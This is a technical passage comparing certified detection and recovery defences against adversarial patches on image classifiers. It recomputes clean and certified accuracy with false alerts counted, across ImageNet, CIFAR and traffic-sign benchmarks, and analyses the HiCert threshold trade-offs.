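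Larger masks require fewer network runs but reduce certified accuracy. With an MAE network, a 2% patch and the strict rule, Li and colleagues certify 74.6% of ImageNet images and Zhou and colleagues certify 69.3%. Li and colleagues' masks are 48 pixels wide, while Zhou and colleagues' 36 masks have to be at least 64 pixels wide to cover every position of the patch, according to the formula for $k$. When Li and colleagues also hide 64×64 pixels, in the row for 4×4 tokens, they certify 70.9%. Of the remaining 1.6-point difference, 1.2 points match the gap between the two networks' undefended accuracies (83.7% and 82.5%). The larger masks therefore lower certified accuracy by nearly four points, but Zhou and colleagues need only a quarter as many runs.

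Using a smaller network can also save time. Huang and colleagues compared transformers with 22 million, 87 million and 304 million parameters on 1,000 ImageNet images. The smallest was the fastest and, to their surprise, also had the highest certified accuracy. They suspect that it fits the training set less closely and so loses less accuracy when tokens are missing. The time saving is clear, but the accuracy ranking is uncertain because the sampling error with 1,000 images is about three points either way.

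Larger tokens also save time. A transformer with 32-pixel tokens splits a 224×224 image into only 49 tokens and needs 36 masks for a 2% patch, compared with 144 for 16-pixel tokens. Huang and colleagues found that it certified about as many images as the 16-pixel version in far less time, and that it was even faster than the adapted Minority Reports on ResNet-50.

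## How much of the reported gain remains when false alerts are counted?

The published clean accuracy of certified detectors on ImageNet rose about 25 points between 2021 and 2022, from 58.5% for Han and colleagues to 83.7% for Li and colleagues. Part of that rise comes from a change in how the papers define clean accuracy.

### Which clean accuracy each paper prints

Huang and colleagues print undefended accuracy, so that readers can see what the base network's pre-training contributes.

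Li and colleagues do not define clean accuracy, but their tables show that it must be undefended accuracy. They report 83.7% for the MAE network at every mask size, from 2×2 tokens to 8×8, and also when the detector guards against two patches. If that figure counted alerts as errors, it would fall as the masks grow, as certified accuracy does, from 77.7% to 53.4%.

The same paper uses "clean accuracy" differently for its recovery method, which classifies many narrow strips of the image and returns the label with the most votes. There the MAE network's figure ranges from 69.5% to 75.8%, depending on the width and spacing of the strips, so it measures the whole defended system. Clean accuracy is 83.7% for detection and 70.4% for recovery at the setting in Li and colleagues' summary table, a gap of 13.3 points. Counting alerts as errors lowers the detector's figure to 74.6% and the gap to 4.2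 points. With the widest strips, recovery reaches 75.8%, which is higher than the detector's 74.6%.

Xiang and Mittal count alerts as errors, as McCoyd and colleagues do. Han and colleagues don't define clean accuracy, but one of their tables has separate columns for the bare model's accuracy, clean accuracy and certified accuracy. Their detector either raises an alert or returns the model's label for the whole image, so only alerts can make its clean accuracy lower than the model's.

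### The scores at a 2% patch, recomputed

The table compares the ImageNet detectors on the same basis. An asterisk marks a figure calculated from published ones. For strict detectors, clean accuracy without false alert equals certified accuracy. Where a paper doesn't report how many images raise an alert, the last column gives the lowest and highest possible rates.

| Detector | Base network | Undefended accuracy | Clean accuracy without false alert | Certified accuracy | False alerts, share of all images |
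|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Xiang and Mittal, threshold 0.5 | BagNet-33 | 63.0% | 60.9% | 39.0% | 2.1–39.1%* |
| Xiang and Mittal, threshold 0.3 | BagNet-33 | 63.0% | 56.1% | 45.4% | 6.9–43.9%* |
| Han and colleagues | ResNet-50 | about 74% | 58.5% | 55.4% | about 16–42%* |
| Minority Reports, adapted by Huang and colleagues | ResNet-50 | 80.6% | 56.0%* | 56.0% | 39.8%* |
| Huang and colleagues | ViT | 81.8% | 67.2%* | 67.2% | 26.5%* |
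| Huang and colleagues, retrained | ViT | 82.7% | 69.4%* | 69.4% | 24.1%* |
| Li and colleagues | MAE | 83.7% | 74.6%* | 74.6% | 9.1–25.4%* |

BagNet-33's undefended accuracy comes from Huang and colleagues' comparison table. The figure for the adapted Minority Reports assumes that it alerts on every image it doesn't verify, as their own detector does.

Li and colleagues' false alert rate is probably near 20%. Huang and colleagues' detector alerts on 65% of the images its network misclassifies, and Zhou and colleagues' strict detector alerts on 62%. If Li and colleagues' detector alerts at a similar rate, misclassified images would add about 10 percentage points to the 9.1 from correctly classified images.

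Counting alerts shrinks the transformers' clean-accuracy lead over ScaleCert, the detector of Han and colleagues. The lead of Li and colleagues' transformer falls from 25.2 points to 16.1. The lead of Huang and colleagues' network without retraining falls from 23.3 points to 8.7, a little over a third of the reported lead. The leads in certified accuracy, 19.2 and 11.8 points, don't change, because these detectors certify an image only if its masked predictions are all correct.

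Between two strict detectors, counting false alerts makes the gain larger. Li and colleagues' undefended accuracy is only 1.9 points higher than Huang and colleagues', but their detector's accuracy on clean images is 7.4 points higher when false alerts count as errors. Most of that gain comes from a network that loses less accuracy when tokens are missing, which undefended accuracy doesn't measure.

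Part of the remaining lead over ScaleCert comes from better base networks. To allow for this, we can compare the share of its network's correct answers that each detector lets through, which is 89% for Li and colleagues' detector, 82% for Huang and colleagues' and about 79% for ScaleCert. By this measure, Huang and colleagues' detector is only slightly better than ScaleCert at avoiding false alerts, and the rest of its clean-accuracy lead comes from a better classifier. But it certifies more of its network's correct answers, 82% compared with about 74% for ScaleCert.

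### Larger patches and other datasets

Reporting a single clean accuracy for all patch sizes hides the most false alerts when the patches are large. Huang and colleagues report the share of images their detector verifies at each size, so the alert rates can be calculated by subtraction. Their paper gives the same clean accuracy, 81.8%, for every row of this table.

| Patch size | Correct, silent | Correct, alert* | Wrong, alert* | All alerts* | All alerts after retraining* |
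|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5% | 72.0% | 9.8% | 9.9% | 19.7% | 18.1% |
| 2.0% | 67.2% | 14.6% | 11.9% | 26.5% | 24.1% |
| 8.2% | 56.4% | 25.4% | 14.2% | 39.6% | 35.1% |
| 25.0% | 37.1% | 44.7% | 16.2% | 60.9% | 51.8% |

In the bottom row, where the masks hide 8×8 tokens, the detector raises false alerts on 44.7% of all test images. These are more than half of the images the network classifies correctly. Alerts on misclassified images increase much more slowly with mask size, since the detector already flags more than half of those images with the smallest masks.

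At a 25% patch, retraining on pictures with missing parts raised clean accuracy without false alert (last column) by 8.5 points, but undefended accuracy by only 0.7 points.

The German traffic signs are an extreme case. Without retraining, the network labels 97.4% of whole signs correctly, but with masks for a 2% patch the detector raises an alert on 58.7% of them. Retraining lowers undefended accuracy slightly, to 97.1%, and cuts the alert rate to 28.8%. On CIFAR-10, the retrained detector alerts on only 6.9% of clean pictures at the same patch size, although its undefended accuracy, 98.8%, is just 1.7 points higher than on the signs. On Food-101, however, retraining raises the alert rate from 25.1% to 29.1%.

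### ScaleCert's small gap

Han and colleagues report a small gap between clean and certified accuracy, but that gap leaves out the correctly classified images on which ScaleCert raises an alert. Their more detailed table shows how many there are. Its rows vary the patch size and the share of strong early positions that the network keeps. The last two columns here are differences between the published columns.

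| Positions kept | Patch size | Bare model | Clean | Certified | Correct, alert* | Correct, silent, not certified* |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 1% | 73.6% | 61.4% | 56.0% | 12.2% | 5.4% |
| 10% | 2% | 73.8% | 58.7% | 51.8% | 15.1% | 6.9% |
| 10% | 3% | 73.2% | 54.0% | 48.6% | 19.2% | 5.4% |
| 15% | 1% | 74.2% | 60.5% | 58.4% | 13.7% | 2.1% |
| 15% | 2% | 74.6% | 58.7% | 54.9% | 15.9% | 3.8% |
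| 15% | 3% | 74.3% | 57.3% | 49.6% | 17.0% | 7.7% |
| 20% | 1% | 75.0% | 62.8% | 60.4% | 12.2% | 2.4% |
| 20% | 2% | 74.4% | 55.9% | 53.3% | 18.5% | 2.6% |
| 20% | 3% | 74.2% | 56.5% | 51.6% | 17.7% | 4.9% |

The detector's clean accuracy is 12 to 14 points below its underlying model's at a 1% patch, 15 to 19 points below at 2%, and 17 to 19 points below at 3%. This difference consists entirely of images that the model classifies correctly but the detector rejects. The detector's certified accuracy is 14.6 to 24.7 points below the model's clean accuracy. For Li and colleagues' detector, that gap is 9.1 points at 1% and 2% patches and 12.8 points at 3%.

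The small gap between ScaleCert's clean and certified accuracy comes largely from its alert rule, which tolerates only a few scattered disagreements. Xiang and Mittal's detector at a threshold of 0.5 has a gap of 21.9 points but rejects only 2.1 points of correctly classified images. McCoyd and colleagues had reached a gap of 1.2 points on CIFAR-10 a year earlier by lowering their threshold.

The headline score for a 2% patch, 58.5% clean and 55.4% certified, doesn't match any row of the detailed table or the separate timing experiments. Those experiments certify between 55.2% and 56.6%, more than the 51.8% in the second row above, which has the same patch size and also keeps 10% of the positions. Han and colleagues don't explain the difference, which may come from how far they merged neighbouring masks. The bare model's accuracy stays between 73.8% and 74.6% in all three rows for a 2% patch,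 so the estimate of about 74% in the recomputed table should still be close.

### Baselines at unfavourable operating points

Han and colleagues list a certified accuracy of 33.9% for Xiang and Mittal's detector on ImageNet, which puts ScaleCert 21.5 points ahead. With Xiang and Mittal's threshold set to 0.3, their detector reaches 45.4% and ScaleCert's lead shrinks to 10.0 points.

The 45.4% is easy to miss because Xiang and Mittal mention it only in the text, not in their table. Li and colleagues' comparison table also lists Xiang and Mittal's detector at 33.9%, next to 74.6% for their own. With the lower threshold, the lead in certified accuracy is 29.2 points instead of 40.7. Li and colleagues' detector is still far ahead on both measures, so the choice of baseline affects the size of the improvement but not the ranking.

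On CIFAR-10, the choice of source does affect the ranking. Han and colleagues report 78.9% clean and 75.3% certified accuracy for ScaleCert at a 2.4% patch, against 78.2% and 74.1% for Xiang and Mittal's detector. Xiang and Mittal report 78.0% and 76.3% for their detector. With their figures, ScaleCert goes from 1.2 points ahead in certified accuracy to 1.0 behind, at nearly the same clean accuracy.

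The scores of Minority Reports on CIFAR-10 vary even more from paper to paper, though all of these are for the same 5×5 patch.

| Where the score appears | Clean accuracy | Certified accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| McCoyd and colleagues, repeated by Xiang and Mittal | 92.4% | 43.8% |
| | 90.6% | 62.1% |
| | 78.8% | 77.6% |
| Huang and colleagues | 92.5% | 43.8% |
| | 92.5% | 62.1% |
| | 92.5% | 77.6% |
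| Han and colleagues | 84.2% | 78.1% |

Huang and colleagues replaced the detectors' clean accuracies with that of the undefended model. This agrees with their own definition, but according to the table caption the numbers come directly from the original papers. A reader would therefore conclude that Minority Reports certifies 77.6% of pictures with no loss of clean accuracy, when the loss is actually 13.7 points. Similarly, they list Xiang and Mittal's detector at 91.32% for all four thresholds on CIFAR-10, while the original paper reports 84.8% down to 78.0%. They leave ScaleCert's clean accuracy blank and note that they couldn't find the figure corresponding to its best certified accuracy.

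Han and colleagues' pair, 84.2% and 78.1%, isn't among the operating points that McCoyd and colleagues published, and it is higher than their third one on both measures. A stronger network could produce it. If so, it is a fairer baseline than the original, and ScaleCert is 5.3 points lower in clean accuracy and 2.8 points lower in certified accuracy.

Huang and colleagues' main comparison also mixes results from before and after retraining. On ImageNet, it pairs their detector's clean accuracy before retraining (81.8%) with its certified accuracy after retraining (69.4%). For the adapted Minority Reports, both figures (75.5% and 56.3%) are from after retraining. The detector's lead in clean accuracy is therefore 6.3 points in the table, but 1.2 points when both methods are measured before retraining, because retraining lowered the ResNet's undefended accuracy by five points.

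On CIFAR-10, the table understates the lead of Huang and colleagues' own detector because it mixes results from before and after retraining. According to their detailed results, the table compares their detector's 84.1% certified accuracy before retraining with 83.3% for the adapted Minority Reports after retraining. With both retrained, the figures are 88.3% and 83.3%, a lead of 5.0 points instead of 0.8.

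### Recovery as a competitor

A recovery method always returns a label, so its clean accuracy already includes every failure a user would see. The comparable figure for a detector is its clean accuracy without false alert. Xiang and colleagues tested PatchCleanser, their double-masking method, with three networks on ImageNet. The table compares its results at a 2% patch with those of the detectors.

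| System | Guaranteed under attack | Undefended accuracy | Correct answers on clean images | Certified accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PatchCleanser, ViT | correct label | 84.8% | 83.9% | 62.1% |
| PatchCleanser, ResNet | correct label | 82.3% | 81.6% | 53.0% |
| PatchCleanser, ResMLP | correct label | 80.2% | 79.4% | 53.8% |
| Li and colleagues, MAE | correct label or alert | 83.7% | 74.6%* | 74.6% |
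| Huang and colleagues, ViT | correct label or alert | 81.8% | 67.2%* | 67.2% |
| Han and colleagues, ResNet-50 | correct label or alert | about 74% | 58.5% | 55.4% |

Li and colleagues' detector gives 9.3 points fewer correct answers on clean images than PatchCleanser, although their printed clean accuracies are nearly equal, at 83.7% and 83.9%. The detector certifies 12.5 points more images, but with a weaker guarantee.

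ScaleCert performs worst when false alerts are counted. PatchCleanser with a ResNet certifies 53.0% of images for recovery, only 2.4 points fewer than ScaleCert certifies for detection, and it answers correctly on 23 points more of the clean images. Its underlying network was about eight points more accurate, which explains only part of the 23-point difference.

The training differs too. Xiang and colleagues trained their networks on images with two 128×128 squares blanked out, while Li and colleagues used theirs unchanged. Huang and colleagues' ViT has the same design as PatchCleanser's but different weights, and its accuracy without a defense is 3.0 percentage points lower.

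Xiang and colleagues avoided most of these differences by running the Minority Reports rule on a ViT with the same masks as PatchCleanser. The detector's certified accuracy peaked at 74.3%. When they set the threshold so that clean accuracy was around 84%, certified accuracy was about 60%, roughly the same as PatchCleanser's. The detector has no advantage there, since it offers a weaker guarantee at similar clean and certified accuracy. Detection is worth considering only at settings where it raises many more false alerts. Under the strict rule, at its highest certified accuracy, the detector loses about 10.5 points of clean accuracy by rejecting images that its network classifies correctly, whereas PatchCleanser loses 0.9 points.

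PatchCleanser loses so little clean accuracy because its second round of masks resolves most of the disagreements that make a detector raise an alert. If one of 36 masks makes the network misread a clean photograph of a dog as a fox, the strict detector raises an alert, whereas PatchCleanser returns "fox" only if the network also predicts "fox" under every second mask.

This can fail on the speed-limit sign whose digits disappear under mask 5. A second mask can't bring the digits back, so the network may well answer "80" every time, and PatchCleanser would then return that wrong answer without any warning. The strict detector would have raised a false alert instead. The loss of 0.9 points suggests that such images are uncommon on ImageNet, although it is a net figure, so any errors that masking happened to correct would offset part of the loss.

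Each additional mask gives a strict detector another chance to raise a false alert, whereas in PatchCleanser it adds a test that a wrong label must pass. In an experiment on 500 ImageNet images, Xiang and colleagues replaced the masks for a 1% square with six sets of masks that together cover any rectangle of that area. Clean accuracy rose from 84.2% to 85.4%, which they explain by the additional tests, though with 500 images the rise is within sampling error. Certified accuracy fell from 68.2% to 49.8%.

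The differences between the two approaches grow with patch size. PatchCleanser certifies 46.1% of images against a 64-pixel patch and 20.5% against a 112-pixel patch, while its clean accuracy stays above 80%. Li and colleagues' detector certifies 67.2% and 53.4% at about the same sizes, and it answers correctly on the same percentages of clean images. At 112 pixels, the detector's certified share is therefore 33 points higher than PatchCleanser's, but its share of correct answers on clean images is at least 26 points lower.

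On CIFAR-10, Huang and colleagues' retrained detector has lower clean and certified accuracy than PatchCleanser. PatchCleanser reaches 98.7% clean accuracy and certifies recovery on 89.1% of pictures at a 2.4% patch. The detector certifies detection on 88.3%, and because it follows the strict rule, it also answers correctly without an alert on only 88.3%. The two methods hide squares of similar size, 66 pixels wide for PatchCleanser and 64 for the detector after enlarging the pictures to 224×224. The likeliest reasons for the gap are PatchCleanser's heavier masking in training and its smaller number of mask positions, 36 against 121. Because recovery implies detection, PatchCleanser's network would certify at least 89.1% as a detector.

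Huang and colleagues didn't compare their scores with PatchCleanser's. They write that they were unaware of PatchCleanser when they drafted their paper, and they describe it as a detection method. Their detector leads PatchCleanser by 5.1 points, or 7.3 after retraining. In their ImageNet table it appears to lead by more than 44 points, because the best recovery method listed there certifies 22.9%.

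On German traffic signs, detection certifies more than recovery but also raises many false alerts. The best recovery method, Saxena and colleagues' mask-aware training with a ResNet-50, certifies 60.0% of signs. Strict detection certifies 70.3% with Huang and colleagues' retrained transformer and 74.3% with Zhou and colleagues' MAE network. Those two detectors reject 26.8% and 23.2% of all clean signs even though their networks classify them correctly. The networks and masks differ, so detection's 10 to 14 point gain over recovery is only a rough estimate.

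## Can a detector certify images that already trigger alerts?

The strict agreement rule alerts on photograph B, the sign that the classifier misreads under mask 5. It cannot certify the photograph, because a sticker in the right place can remove the alert. Xiang and Mittal's certificate has the same limit. On ImageNet, the strict rule certifies practically none of the clean images on which it alerts.

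In December 2025, Zhou and colleagues published HiCert, a detector that certifies most images that already trigger alerts. It uses the network's confidence in its wrong predictions on masked copies, which the strict rule ignores. It needs the same masked copies as the strict rule, so it takes the same time.

### The rule and its proof

Write $c_i(x)$ for the confidence of the masked prediction $f_i(x)$, and $\tau$ for a threshold between 0 and 1. HiCert certifies a clean image $x$ with true label $y$ if, for every mask $i$,

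$$f_i(x)=y \quad\text{or}\quad c_i(x)<\tau.$$

Wrong masked predictions are therefore acceptable as long as the network is unsure of them. At run time, HiCert raises an alert on an image $\hat{x}$ if, for any mask $i$,

$$f_i(\hat{x})\neq f(\hat{x}) \quad\text{or}\quad c_i(\hat{x})<\tau.$$

It stays silent only if all masked predictions match the label for the whole image and all of them are confident.

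Suppose the network predicts 80 for photograph B under mask 5 with a confidence of 0.6, and 30 under the other eight masks. With $\tau=0.8$, the photograph passes certification even though it raises an alert. The table shows the worst-case attack with a sticker that changes the label for the whole sign to 80, where all eight predictions the sticker can influence become 80 with high confidence.

| Mask that hides the sticker | Its prediction, which the attacker cannot change | Strict rule | HiCert, threshold 0.8 |
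|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 30 | alert | alert, because 30 differs from 80 |
| 5 | 80, confidence 0.6 | silent, "80" | alert, because 0.6 is below 0.8 |

The general proof follows the same two rows. Let $x$ be a certified image and $x'$ a patched version that the classifier labels wrongly, so $f(x')\neq y$. Some mask $i$ hides the whole patch, so the masked copies of $x$ and $x'$ are identical and receive the same label and confidence.

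1. If $f_i(x)=y$, then $f_i(x')=y$ too. This differs from the wrong label $f(x')$, so HiCert alerts.
2. If $f_i(x)\neq y$, the certificate guarantees $c_i(x)<\tau$, and so $c_i(x')<\tau$. HiCert alerts because of the low confidence, whether or not the prediction matches $f(x')$.

Every wrong label on a patched version of a certified image therefore triggers an alert. This all-harm guarantee does not cover the clean image, which may also trigger an alert.

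The proof also shows where the extra false alerts come from. At run time the detector has no access to the true label, so it cannot distinguish a low-confidence wrong prediction from a low-confidence right one and must alert on both. If all 36 masked predictions on a photograph are correct but one has a confidence of 0.7, the strict rule certifies the photograph without an alert. HiCert with a threshold of 0.8 certifies it on the same grounds, but also raises an alert. The photograph's owner gains nothing from this alert, but the rule that causes it is needed for the guarantee on other images.

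The number of images that benefit depends on the network's confidence in its wrong predictions on masked copies. For each ImageNet image with at least one wrong masked prediction, Zhou and colleagues measured the highest confidence among the wrong predictions. With the MAE network and a 2% patch, this confidence was below 0.5 for 39.9% of these images, below 0.8 for 79.8% and below 0.9 for 92.0%.

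### One scale for both thresholds

At a threshold of 0, no confidence counts as low, so HiCert is the same as the strict agreement rule. At a threshold of 1, every confidence counts as low, so HiCert certifies and alerts on every image. Xiang and Mittal's rule is also the strict rule at 0, but raising its threshold leads to fewer alerts, not more.

The table orders the detectors from the one that never alerts to the one that always does. All rows use ImageNet, the same MAE network, the same 36 masks and a 2% patch. The alert rates are sums of groups that Zhou and colleagues list separately.

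| Detector | Alerts, share of all clean images | Clean accuracy without false alert | Certified accuracy | Accuracy among silent images | False silent ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Never alerts | 0% | 82.5% | 0% | 82.5% | 100% |
| Xiang and Mittal, 0.9 | 0.2% | 82.4% | 13.7% | 82.6% | 99.7% |
| Xiang and Mittal, 0.8 | 0.8% | 82.0% | 42.4% | 82.7% | 98.3% |
| Xiang and Mittal, 0.7 | 2.1% | 81.2% | 51.5% | 82.9% | 95.5% |
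| Xiang and Mittal, 0.6 | 4.3% | 80.0% | 57.0% | 83.6% | 89.8% |
| Xiang and Mittal, 0.5 | 8.0% | 77.9% | 61.4% | 84.7% | 80.3% |
| Strict rule | 24.1% | 69.3% | 69.3% | 91.3% | 37.9% |
| HiCert, 0.5 | 34.9% | 61.4% | 77.9% | 94.3% | 21.3% |
| HiCert, 0.6 | 40.2% | 57.0% | 80.0% | 95.5% | 15.5% |
| HiCert, 0.7 | 46.7% | 51.5% | 81.2% | 96.6% | 10.3% |
| HiCert, 0.8 | 56.6% | 42.4% | 82.0% | 97.5% | 6.1% |
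| HiCert, 0.9 | 86.1% | 13.7% | 82.4% | 98.6% | 1.3% |
| Always alerts | 100% | 0% | 82.5% | undefined | 0% |

Clean accuracy without false alert and certified accuracy swap values on opposite sides of the strict rule. At a threshold of 0.8, Xiang and Mittal's rule has 82.0% clean accuracy without false alert and 42.4% certified accuracy, while HiCert has 42.4% and 82.0%.

This follows from the two rules. Suppose the classifier labels an image correctly. If all the wrong masked predictions have low confidence, Xiang and Mittal's rule raises no alert and HiCert certifies the image. If all the masked predictions are correct and confident, Xiang and Mittal's rule certifies the image and HiCert raises no alert. So each method's certified accuracy equals the other's clean accuracy without false alert, for any network and at every threshold, except when a confidence equals the threshold.

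At 0.8, Xiang and Mittal's rule correctly classifies 39.6% of images without alerting on them or certifying them. HiCert certifies these same images but also alerts on them. Neither method gives both a guarantee and a usable answer for more images than the strict rule does.

### From 9.1 points to 0.1

Zhou and colleagues report as their main result that HiCert reduces the gap between clean and certified accuracy on ImageNet, with a 2% patch, from 9.1 points to 0.1. The larger gap comes from the 83.7% clean accuracy and 74.6% certified accuracy that Li and colleagues published for their strict detector. HiCert has 82.5% clean accuracy and 82.4% certified accuracy at a threshold of 0.9.

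Those two results use different networks and masks. With Zhou and colleagues' network and masks, the strict rule has a gap of 13.2 points, so in a like-for-like comparison HiCert narrows the gap by more than the headline figure.

At that threshold, HiCert raises an alert on 83.4% of the clean images that the classifier labels correctly. Zhou and colleagues give this figure in their detailed results but not beside the headline result. Of all clean images, including misclassified ones, 86.1% trigger an alert and only 13.7% are classified correctly without one.

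The headline compares undefended accuracy with a certified accuracy that counts clean images even if they trigger alerts. Under these conventions, the always-alert detector has a gap of zero. McCoyd and colleagues and Xiang and Mittal count only images that trigger no alert when clean. Counted their way, HiCert's certified accuracy would be 13.7% at a threshold of 0.9, and no threshold could beat the strict rule's 69.3%.

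Zhou and colleagues say that false alerts rise sharply above a threshold of 0.8. They suggest 0.8 for safety-critical uses and lower values for users who want fewer alerts. They defend the alerts by arguing that safety usually matters more than usefulness in such systems. At 0.8, the gap is 0.5 points and the detector alerts on 56.6% of clean images.

### What each increase in the threshold buys

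Certified accuracy leaves out the certificates that HiCert issues for misclassified images. The next table shows these separately, alongside the gain in certified accuracy and the loss of correct answers. All figures are differences from the strict rule, in percentage points of the ImageNet test set.

| Threshold | Correct answers lost to alerts | Correctly classified images newly certified | Misclassified images newly certified |
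|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 7.9 | 8.6 | 3.7 |
| 0.6 | 12.3 | 10.7 | 6.0 |
| 0.7 | 17.8 | 11.9 | 8.9 |
| 0.8 | 26.9 | 12.7 | 11.9 |
| 0.9 | 55.6 | 13.1 | 15.2 |

At a threshold of 0.5, HiCert loses 7.9 points of correct answers and certifies another 12.3% of the images. That looks like a reasonable trade for a system that can handle the alerts. Raising the threshold from 0.8 to 0.9 loses another 28.7 points of correct answers in return for 0.4 points of certified accuracy and 3.3 points of misclassified images.

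The loss is so steep at the end because the MAE network's predictions on masked images rarely have very high confidence. Of the images whose 36 masked predictions are all correct, 61% have a confidence of at least 0.8 under every mask, but only 20% reach 0.9 under every mask.

Comparing HiCert with the strict rule at equal alert rates is difficult. With the same network and masks, HiCert alerts on every image that the strict rule alerts on, and on others, so the rates can match only at thresholds so low that HiCert behaves like the strict rule. Zhou and colleagues found that alerts and certificates barely change between thresholds of 0 and 0.4.

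A strict detector can also reach HiCert's alert rate by using larger masks, which lets it guard against larger patches. Li and colleagues' strict detector, built for patches up to 81 pixels wide, rejects 20.8% of the test images although the classifier labels them correctly, compared with 21.1% for HiCert at 0.5. The strict detector certifies 62.9% of images against patches covering 13% of the picture, while HiCert certifies 77.9% against patches covering 2%.

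Another option is to use smaller masks. HiCert at 0.5 has 3.3 points more certified accuracy but 13.2 points fewer correct answers than Li and colleagues' strict detector for a 2% patch, whose masks are 48 pixels wide. The comparison slightly disadvantages HiCert, which could also use the smaller masks with about four times the computation. Still, it suggests that a designer with computing time to spare should shrink the masks before raising the threshold.

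### Other test sets and networks

Zhou and colleagues also tested HiCert on CIFAR-100 and the German traffic signs. They do not report false alerts for these datasets, but the rates can be derived from the mirror relation, because HiCert's clean accuracy without false alert equals the certified accuracy they report for Xiang and Mittal's rule. The table uses the MAE network, with a 2.4% patch on CIFAR-100 and a 2% patch on the signs. The network's undefended accuracy is 90.2% on CIFAR-100 and 97.5% on the signs.

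| Detector | CIFAR-100, certified | CIFAR-100, correct and silent | Traffic signs, certified | Traffic signs, correct and silent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strict rule | 75.0% | 75.0% | 74.3% | 74.3% |
| HiCert, 0.5 | 81.2% | 69.2% | 80.7% | 69.0% |
| HiCert, 0.6 | 84.0% | 65.4% | 84.2% | 65.4% |
| HiCert, 0.7 | 86.6% | 60.4% | 87.7% | 61.0% |
| HiCert, 0.8 | 88.4% | 52.0% | 91.7% | 54.1% |
| HiCert, 0.9 | 89.9% | 18.8% | 96.6% | 39.9% |

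At 0.9, certified accuracy is only 0.3 points below undefended accuracy on CIFAR-100 and 0.9 points below it on the signs. The gap is similar on ImageNet. The detector alerts on 79% of the correctly classified CIFAR-100 images and 59% of the correctly classified signs.

The results depend more on the network than on the test set. Zhou and colleagues give results for three networks with a 16-pixel patch and a threshold of 0.8. The last column is again calculated from the mirror relation.

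| Network | Test set | Undefended accuracy | Strict rule, certified | HiCert, certified | HiCert, correct and silent |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MAE | ImageNet | 82.5% | 71.7% | 82.1% | 45.1% |
| | CIFAR-100 | 90.2% | 78.8% | 89.4% | 57.1% |
| | Traffic signs | 97.5% | 82.2% | 93.0% | 66.2% |
| ViT | ImageNet | 81.7% | 68.9% | 78.1% | 62.1% |
| | CIFAR-100 | 92.3% | 81.7% | 87.4% | 76.0% |
| | Traffic signs | 98.8% | 59.1% | 80.7% | 47.5% |
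| ResNet | ImageNet | 80.4% | 61.1% | 76.7% | 51.1% |
| | CIFAR-100 | 88.8% | 62.9% | 80.5% | 49.8% |
| | Traffic signs | 97.9% | 42.8% | 80.6% | 29.8% |

With MAE, HiCert gains 10 or 11 points of certified accuracy and loses 16 to 27 points of correct answers. With the other two networks, it gains at least as much as it loses. On traffic signs, the ResNet gains 37.8 points of certified accuracy and loses 13.0 points of correct answers. This is probably HiCert's best published result, although the final detector gives a usable answer for fewer than a third of the signs.

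Comparing two networks at the same confidence threshold is not very informative, because some networks are more confident than others. On ImageNet, among the images whose masked predictions are all correct, 90% keep a confidence of at least 0.8 under every mask with the ViT, 84% with the ResNet and 63% with MAE. Rescaling a network's output scores can also lower its confidence on every input without changing any predicted label. At a fixed threshold, this would raise both HiCert's certified accuracy and its number of alerts.

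The gap also remains with the other networks. For a 2% patch on ImageNet at 0.8, HiCert probably certifies 73.6% with the ViT and 70.1% with the ResNet, which is 8 and 10 points below their undefended accuracy. Zhou and colleagues' text gives these two figures the other way round, but the same passage reports that Xiang and Mittal's rule certifies 57.8% with the ResNet and the strict rule 55.9%. That is impossible, because every image that Xiang and Mittal's rule certifies also passes the strict test. Swapping the network labels removes the contradiction.

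### Larger masks barely reduce certified accuracy

When Zhou and colleagues increased the patch from 16 to 112 pixels on ImageNet, with MAE and a threshold of 0.8, HiCert kept more than 90% of its certified accuracy and the strict rule kept 65.6%. Against the 112-pixel patch, which covers a quarter of the picture, HiCert certifies at least 74% of images and the strict rule 47%. By the mirror relation, HiCert classifies only about 22% of images correctly without an alert, so it rejects roughly three quarters of the images that the classifier gets right.

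Cutting the number of masks for a 2% patch from 36 to 4 produced the same pattern. It reduced the time per image from 155 to 20 milliseconds, but each of the four masks has to hide about a third of the picture. The share of certified images hardly changed, and the false alert rate rose by about 5%.

This happens because, when a large mask hides most of an object, the network often gives a wrong label with low confidence. Such an image fails the strict certification test but passes HiCert's. High certified accuracy under the strict test therefore shows that the network recognises partly hidden objects. Under HiCert, it may also reflect low confidence, and the false alert rate is needed to distinguish the two.

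### Real attacks

Zhou and colleagues also ran their gradient-based attack against HiCert, using patches of 32, 64 and 96 pixels. They report the defence success ratio, which is the share of images for which the attack never produced a wrong label without triggering an alert.

On ImageNet, the strict rule failed against the attack on more than a quarter of the images at every patch size. In the one comparison reported with exact figures, HiCert with a threshold of 0.8 had a success ratio of 94%, compared with 67.2% for the strict rule. Depending on patch size, the strict rule failed on 18.6% to 27.7% of the CIFAR-100 images and 6.8% to 18.8% of the signs. HiCert's success ratio stayed above 80% for every dataset and patch size.

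An attacker who took the detector into account could also try to raise the confidence of the masked predictions, which might defeat HiCert on more of the uncertified images. But at 0.8, HiCert certifies 93.8% of ImageNet images against a 2% patch, including misclassified ones, so an attack could succeed on at most 6.2%.

Like certified accuracy, the success ratio does not account for false alerts, so the always-alert detector would score 100%. At this threshold HiCert alerts on more than half of the clean ImageNet images, so for most images the attacker has to remove an existing alert.

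### Images the classifier gets wrong

Earlier detectors give almost no guarantee for images that the classifier gets wrong without any attack. The strict rule alerts on most of them, but an attacker may be able to suppress the alert. Zhou and colleagues describe a cliff warning sign that the classifier mislabels as a no-limit sign. The detector alerts on the clean sign, but a patch would remove the alert if it made the masked predictions agree and left the wrong label unchanged. They found a similar case in ImageNet, where a patch could change the label of a revolver photograph to tin-opener without triggering an alert from the earlier detectors.

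HiCert can certify images that already trigger alerts. At a threshold of 0.8 it certifies 68% of the misclassified ImageNet images, and at 0.5 about 21%. All of these raise an alert when clean. Zhou and colleagues attribute this to the rarity of misclassified images with strong support for the true label, but it already follows from the theorem. A clean image counts as a patched version of itself in which the patch changes nothing, so if its label is wrong, a certificate guarantees an alert.

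The false silent ratio is the share of misclassified clean images that raise no alert. It is measured without an attacker and comes with no guarantee. HiCert lowers it from the strict rule's 37.9% to 21.3% at a threshold of 0.5 and 1.3% at 0.9, but it also alerts on correctly classified images. At 0.5, it alerts on 79% of the misclassified images and 26% of the correctly classified ones, so an alert helps tell the two apart. At 0.9 the figures are 99% and 83%, so an alert is only weak evidence that the label is wrong.

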